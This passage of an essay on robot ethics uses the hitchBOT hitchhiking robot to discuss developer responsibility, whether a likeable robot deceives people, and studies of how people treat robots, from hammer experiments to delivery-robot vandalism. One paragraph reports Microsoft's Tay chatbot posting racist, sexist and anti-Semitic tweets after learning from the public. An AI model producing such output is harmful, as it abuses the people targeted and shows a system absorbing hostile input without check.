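Under the Rules, developers are answerable only for effects they could reasonably foresee. Nobody could have predicted that particular attack, but Smith and Zeller say they were always aware of the risks of letting the robot hitchhike and thought the rewards greater. They estimate that about one in a hundred encounters a hitchhiker has is with a potentially violent person, because a Swedish study found that 1 per cent of the population had committed most of the violent crimes.

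On that figure, a robot that meets 100 strangers has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one such person (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). This estimate is crude because a potentially violent person is peaceful on most days, as Smith and Zeller recognise, and breaking a robot is not the same as assaulting someone. Still, it shows how a small risk at each meeting becomes a large one for a robot whose purpose is to meet strangers.

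More generally, Wolf and colleagues name five features that affect how much responsibility developers bear for what happens to their software after its release: how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, how sensitive its data are, how far the developers know or control its future users, and whether it is for general or special purposes. They judge the writers of a basic device driver much like the makers of paint and brushes, who are not to blame when someone paints a racist sign. But a professor who puts hacking software on an open website bears more responsibility than one who shows it only to a class of security professionals.

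hitchBOT resembles the software on the open website. Its makers could not choose who stopped for it, and they had built it for one special purpose. It also took photographs and tracked its own location, which could reveal things about its hosts. The low physical risk to people points the other way. The comparison is imperfect, because the paper deals with what people do with software and the attackers did something to a robot, but on balance it supports the chapter's view that developers stay responsible when they are far away.

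Knowing less about future users increases a developer's responsibility, although the Rules excuse effects that nobody could foresee. Someone who releases a thing to the whole public can foresee that a few people will be careless or hostile, even without knowing which ones. The developer then has to plan for the range of likely reactions, as Smith and Zeller did in part when they hid the robot's location from crowds.

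Luck complicates the judgement. hitchBOT crossed Canada safely and its makers won praise. They took much the same risk in the United States, and afterwards wondered if they had been too optimistic. Philosophers call this moral luck, where we judge people partly on things beyond their control. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky accept that luck is a factor but deny that it ever excuses a failure to think about consequences. So if it was careless to leave the robot by the road in Massachusetts, it was probably careless to do so in Nova Scotia too.

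Developers have more to foresee when their machines learn from the public. In 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic tweets. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that developers of software that learns this way have an "additional burden of care". Most of that burden did not apply to hitchBOT's team, because strangers could break the robot but could not teach it to insult people.

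### Is a likeable robot a deception?

hitchBOT's makers designed it to make people want to help, and the fifth of the Rules forbids deceiving users "explicitly or implicitly". Sharkey and Sharkey quote a broad definition from the authors' 2015 paper, on which deception occurs if a machine's behaviour leads someone "to believe or behave as if the machine is human" or some other living thing. The words "or behave" make a great difference. A driver who chats with hitchBOT behaves rather as if it were alive, while knowing perfectly well that it is a bucket. So hitchBOT may count as deceptive on this definition even if it never gave anyone a false belief, which seems too strict. By that standard a doll deceives the child who puts it to bed.

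In 2015, Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller focused more narrowly, mainly on developers who deliberately and successfully deceive users. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper also set a high bar, counting a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into thinking it is a real human or animal. By that standard, hitchBOT is plainly not deceptive. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that deception needs no intention, since some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby even though its makers did not intend this. They think deception in robotics is wrong when it harms people or society, and that developers share the responsibility if they should have foreseen the harm. This is the most useful test for hitchBOT, and it directs attention to young children and others who might really have thought the robot had feelings.

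Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, is less worried about robots that seem to have feelings. He argues that outward behaviour is the best evidence we have of anyone's inner life, so a robot that consistently behaves as if it cares is not deceptive merely because it is a robot. hitchBOT would not have seemed to care for long, since a driver who talked to it for an hour would have noticed how little it understood. Danaher worries more about robots that conceal an ability, such as one that averts its eyes while a hidden camera keeps recording. A driver who didn't know about hitchBOT's camera would therefore have had a stronger complaint than one who was only misled by its smile.

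Many people seem to share Danaher's concern about hidden abilities but not his tolerance of pretended feelings. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a study in which most participants who considered a hidden ability thought that nothing could justify it, and about half of those who considered a faked inner state thought the same. Participants tended to blame developers or owners for the deceptions they rejected. This matches Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller's view of who is responsible, although a survey can't show that they are right.

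Danaher also asks whose motives a robot's signals serve and compares the problem to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which one man writes love letters for another to send. hitchBOT's ghostwritten tweets fit the comparison almost exactly, although the motive behind them was friendly.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, suggest asking whether a humanlike feature is functionally necessary, socially appropriate and ethically permissible. hitchBOT could hardly have hitchhiked without a thumb, and its face helped drivers recognize it as a hitchhiker. The first-person tweets were not needed to get a lift, though they made the robot much more famous. A line on the account saying that people wrote the tweets would have removed most of the objection to them.

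## How do people treat robots they meet or follow?

Someone can feel sorry for a robot without believing that it can be wronged, and someone who does believe it can be wronged may be mistaken. Most research on how people treat robots is about the feeling and some is about the belief, but none of it can establish by itself that a robot has moral standing. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, similarly distinguishes whether a robot can or should be a moral patient from whether people perceive it as one. Banks asked 442 people in the United States to describe how humans might treat robots well or badly, and they could readily imagine robots benefiting and suffering. They were imagining this on request, however, and may not have believed it.

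### The tweets about hitchBOT

Fraser and colleagues collected 188,082 tweets that mentioned hitchBOT's Twitter account between May 2014 and November 2015. They removed duplicates, retweets with nothing added, the robot's own tweets, and anything not in English, French, German or Dutch. People posted 45,287 of the remaining 63,632 tweets after hitchBOT was destroyed.

They then matched the words to two emotion lexicons, which are lists of words that members of the public have rated. One records whether a word is associated with any of eight emotions, such as anger or trust. The other scores words from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Among the matched words, anger words were 4.7 times as frequent after the attack as before it, disgust words 3.8 times and sadness words 3.6 times. The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55.

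These are large changes, and many people were clearly upset. But tweets that only passed on the news would also have raised the figures, because "destroyed" is a strongly negative word. It was the most common such word, with 3,061 uses, compared with 413 for "murder" and 178 for "wrong".

Counting single words also ignores their context. Trust words became slightly more common after the attack, partly because people were being ironic about the "city of brotherly love". Germans seemed unusually disgusted while hitchBOT toured their country, mostly because the lexicon translated *schade*, which usually meant "what a pity", as "bummer".

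Fraser and colleagues conclude that people saw hitchBOT's destruction as morally wrong. Words like "shame", "blame" and "crime" fit that conclusion, but word counts do not measure moral judgments, and people can think an act is wrong without thinking it wronged the robot. One Twitter user mourned a "long, successful experiment in trust", which makes the researchers the victims. Another felt sorry for "poor little hitchy". A few people gave the robot a personality and were glad it was gone. One wrote that "he was a smug bastard and deserved to die". Fraser and colleagues treat such examples as anecdotal, but the examples show that someone can talk about a robot as a person and have no sympathy for it.

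The people tweeting had chosen to mention hitchBOT, most of its followers never met it, and Twitter encourages strong language. Two of the study's five authors, Smith and Zeller, also created the robot. Their involvement probably made little difference to the counts, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the reaction was too intense for mere property damage. A good test of that claim would compare the reaction with the response to something like the vandalism of a popular statue, which can also make people very angry.

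### Asking people to hit a robot

An experiment is a better test of whether presentation affects how people treat a robot, because the researcher can change the presentation and keep the robot the same. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) told 101 participants to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy robot, with a mallet. They first watched the robot, which either moved around or stayed still. Some then read that it was called Frank, that he was friendly and liked to play, and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had lived in the lab for months and had behaved oddly since getting out of the building, and the rest read nothing.

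People hesitated for an average of 5.44 seconds before hitting Frank and 6.06 seconds before hitting the unnamed robot with a history, but only 3.53 seconds when there was no story. The difference between the two story conditions was not significant, so a story seems to make people hesitate longer even without a name. People with high empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, hesitated longer than people with low empathic concern (6.39 seconds against 3.55). This suggests that at least some of the hesitation came from empathy and not from reluctance to break something valuable.

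The stories raised the average hesitation from 2.58 to 6.45 seconds when the robot kept still, but the difference was small and not significant when it moved. Darling and colleagues could not fully explain this. They suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements disappointed people who had just read about its personality. hitchBOT was more like the motionless toy, since it had a name and a long story and could barely move.

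The experiment is fairly good evidence for the first step in Grodzinsky, Wolf and Miller's argument, that a robot's interface influences how people relate to it. But the effect was a few seconds' delay in a laboratory, and a story on a sheet of paper is only part of what they mean by an interface. We also can't infer from the delay whether anyone thought that hitting Frank would wrong him.

Coeckelbergh goes further and takes the result to show that, "descriptively", a robot's moral standing depends on how people talk about it and to it. That is true if moral standing means the consideration people actually give a robot. But the finding is then about the participants, and it leaves open whether Frank deserved the extra two seconds.

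An earlier experiment suggests that unease may not restrain people much. Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007), in *To kill a mockingbird robot*, let 25 students play for three minutes with a small crawling robot that responded to a torch. The robot followed the light well for some students, but for the others the researchers had adjusted a sensor so that it wandered at random. An experimenter then told every student that the robot was not intelligent enough, handed them a hammer and told them to kill it immediately, supposedly to stop it passing on its "genes" to the next generation of robots. If a student hesitated, the experimenter repeated the instruction.

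Several students protested. One said "The robot is innocent" and another said "This is inhumane!" These remarks express more than unease, because calling something innocent implies that it can be wronged. But the students may have been half joking, and they all appear to have gone on to destroy the robot.

Students hit the robot that followed the light 3.4 times on average and the one that wandered 9.6 times. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that a robot's intelligence affects how destructively people behave, but they regard this as an indication more than a proof because the groups were so small. The number of blows is also a doubtful measure of reluctance. The students could stop once the robot was dead, so a student who hit it very hard might have needed only one blow. The team had also meant to time the students' hesitation, but the camera recorded no sound.

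Both experiments involve obedience, which makes them poor models of the attack on hitchBOT in Philadelphia. As far as anyone knows, no authority told the attackers they had to destroy it.

### Robots at home

Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, studied what people wrote in online forums about AIBO, a robot dog. They found that 60 per cent wrote about AIBO as having mental states and 59 per cent described some social rapport with it. Fraser and colleagues report that only 12 per cent wrote that AIBO had moral standing, such as a right not to be mistreated. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* reports that under 10 per cent of owners thought AIBO had rights or could be blamed.

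The category differs slightly from moral standing as philosophers use the term, because it included holding AIBO responsible for what it did, which would make AIBO a moral agent. The other 88 per cent did not necessarily deny that AIBO had moral standing, since many may never have raised the subject. But people who wrote so freely about AIBO's mental states could easily have mentioned its rights, and few did. Some forum users were nonetheless outraged when an AIBO went into the garbage on live television. It seems that people can be upset by the mistreatment of a robot without believing that robots in general have rights.

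Mollen, van der Putten and Darling (2023), in *Bonding with a Couchsurfing Robot*, took their method from hitchBOT. They built four 12 cm cubes called BlockBots, each with a smiling face on a small screen. All a BlockBot could do was switch to a sleeping face while charging. Each had a request on its back, written in the first person, for a place to stay and then an introduction to a friend, along with a phone number hosts could use to tell the robot's "parents" how it was getting on. The first hosts came from the researchers' social circle and knew about the study, but the team asked them not to tell the next hosts.

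Fourteen participants sent 39 messages, 39 pictures and five videos over about eleven weeks in 2020. Of them, 86 per cent gave their BlockBot a name or a gender, or wrote in its voice. More than half credited it with some kind of mind, for instance by writing that it had been happy at a barbecue. Hosts took BlockBots to a construction job, to a gym and for a walk in the woods.

Some hosts were less devoted. One wrote that her BlockBot had gradually lost its "magic robot powers" and become part of the interior, like a lamp. Another, who had a young child and a cat, never passed the robot on and apologised for being such a bad parent. A few others felt guilty about neglecting theirs. This guilt comes closest to a belief that the robot could be wronged, but Mollen and colleagues accept that their participants may have been playing along.

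Some BlockBots got new names when they moved to a new home. Jules became Rust, and Brenda became Boxxie. This fits the idea that a robot has a separate relationship with each person it meets. hitchBOT's drivers had less freedom to invent a character for it, because it already had one that was famous from Twitter.

The study had no comparison group and no data from hosts who didn't write in. Mollen and colleagues think spending time with a robot and sharing experiences with it helps people bond with it. They may be right, but the smiling face and first-person message could also explain much of the attachment.

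BlockBots are also weak evidence of how strangers treat robots in public, because people passed them on to friends. The researchers kept them off the streets partly because they feared somebody would destroy them. In their pilot study, which is closer to hitchBOT's situation, they left cheap cardboard figures outdoors on the Dutch island of Schiermonnikoog, with a sign asking people to take them along. People rescued the figures from the rain, "fed" them, patched them up and took them on holiday outings, and the project lasted at least two weeks. But a holiday island is a fairly easy test.

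### Robots in the street

People now encounter delivery robots every day, and some people are hostile to them. Uber Eats robots arrived in Philadelphia in early 2026, and within three weeks people had sat on them, covered them in graffiti and kicked one over, according to Billy Penn (2026). Somebody wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on one, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Each incident prompted comparisons with hitchBOT.

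It is hard to say how common such attacks are, because people share videos of robots being kicked, not of routine deliveries. Avride, which makes the robots, told Fox News that there had been only a few cases of vandalism, but it has an interest in saying so. The chief executive of Serve Robotics, another company, told Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that repairing robots after people kick, ride or deface them has become a cost of doing business.

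The most relevant recent experiments are by Lindsay Ouellette, who studied the abuse of mobile robots for her doctoral dissertation at Temple University in Philadelphia. She wanted to know whether people would kick a robot because they thought it deserved it, for malfunctioning or being in the way, or because they would get something for it, in this case $100. Ouellette expected the malfunction to matter more, but the money was the stronger motive. She also told Billy Penn that people were about as willing to harm a robot with humanlike features as one without them.

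These results match the hammer study's in that people will damage a robot if they have a reason to. Darling's results could also be right, though they may seem to contradict these, because Darling changed the robot's story and Ouellette changed its design. Earlier research reviewed in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) found that people feel more empathy for robots with more humanlike features. That is compatible with these results, because someone can feel sorry for a robot and still kick it for $100.

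Ouellette's main result was that humanlike features made little difference. She also found that dehumanization helped make the harm seem normal to people who had kicked the robots. Her adviser, the psychologist Donald Hantula, thinks delivery robots should stay "rectangles on wheels", which may be good advice but goes beyond the main result.

*Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier research in Tallinn, where passers-by helped delivery robots stuck in the snow. The Tallinn researchers thought that the robots' cuteness encouraged people to help. A robot stuck in the snow is rather like hitchBOT by the side of the road, since both have an obvious problem that a stranger can solve.

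People may also object to robots for reasons that have little to do with how the robots look. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports that Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, made a habit of standing in front of Philadelphia's delivery robots and intends to continue. *Robot Vandalism* (2026) argues that some attacks on robots are political. It compares the destruction of hitchBOT with the vandalism of a Knightscope robot in San Francisco in 2017 and the burning of driverless Waymo cars in Los Angeles in 2025. Someone who burns a car in protest may have no opinion about whether a car can be wronged. The attack on hitchBOT is harder to call political because nobody knows who did it or why.

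A driverless car under attack may have a person inside. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes an attack that January on a Waymo carrying a passenger. He stopped using the service for a time afterwards, and said he would avoid it at night unless Waymo changed its policy of not intervening when a hostile person threatens riders.
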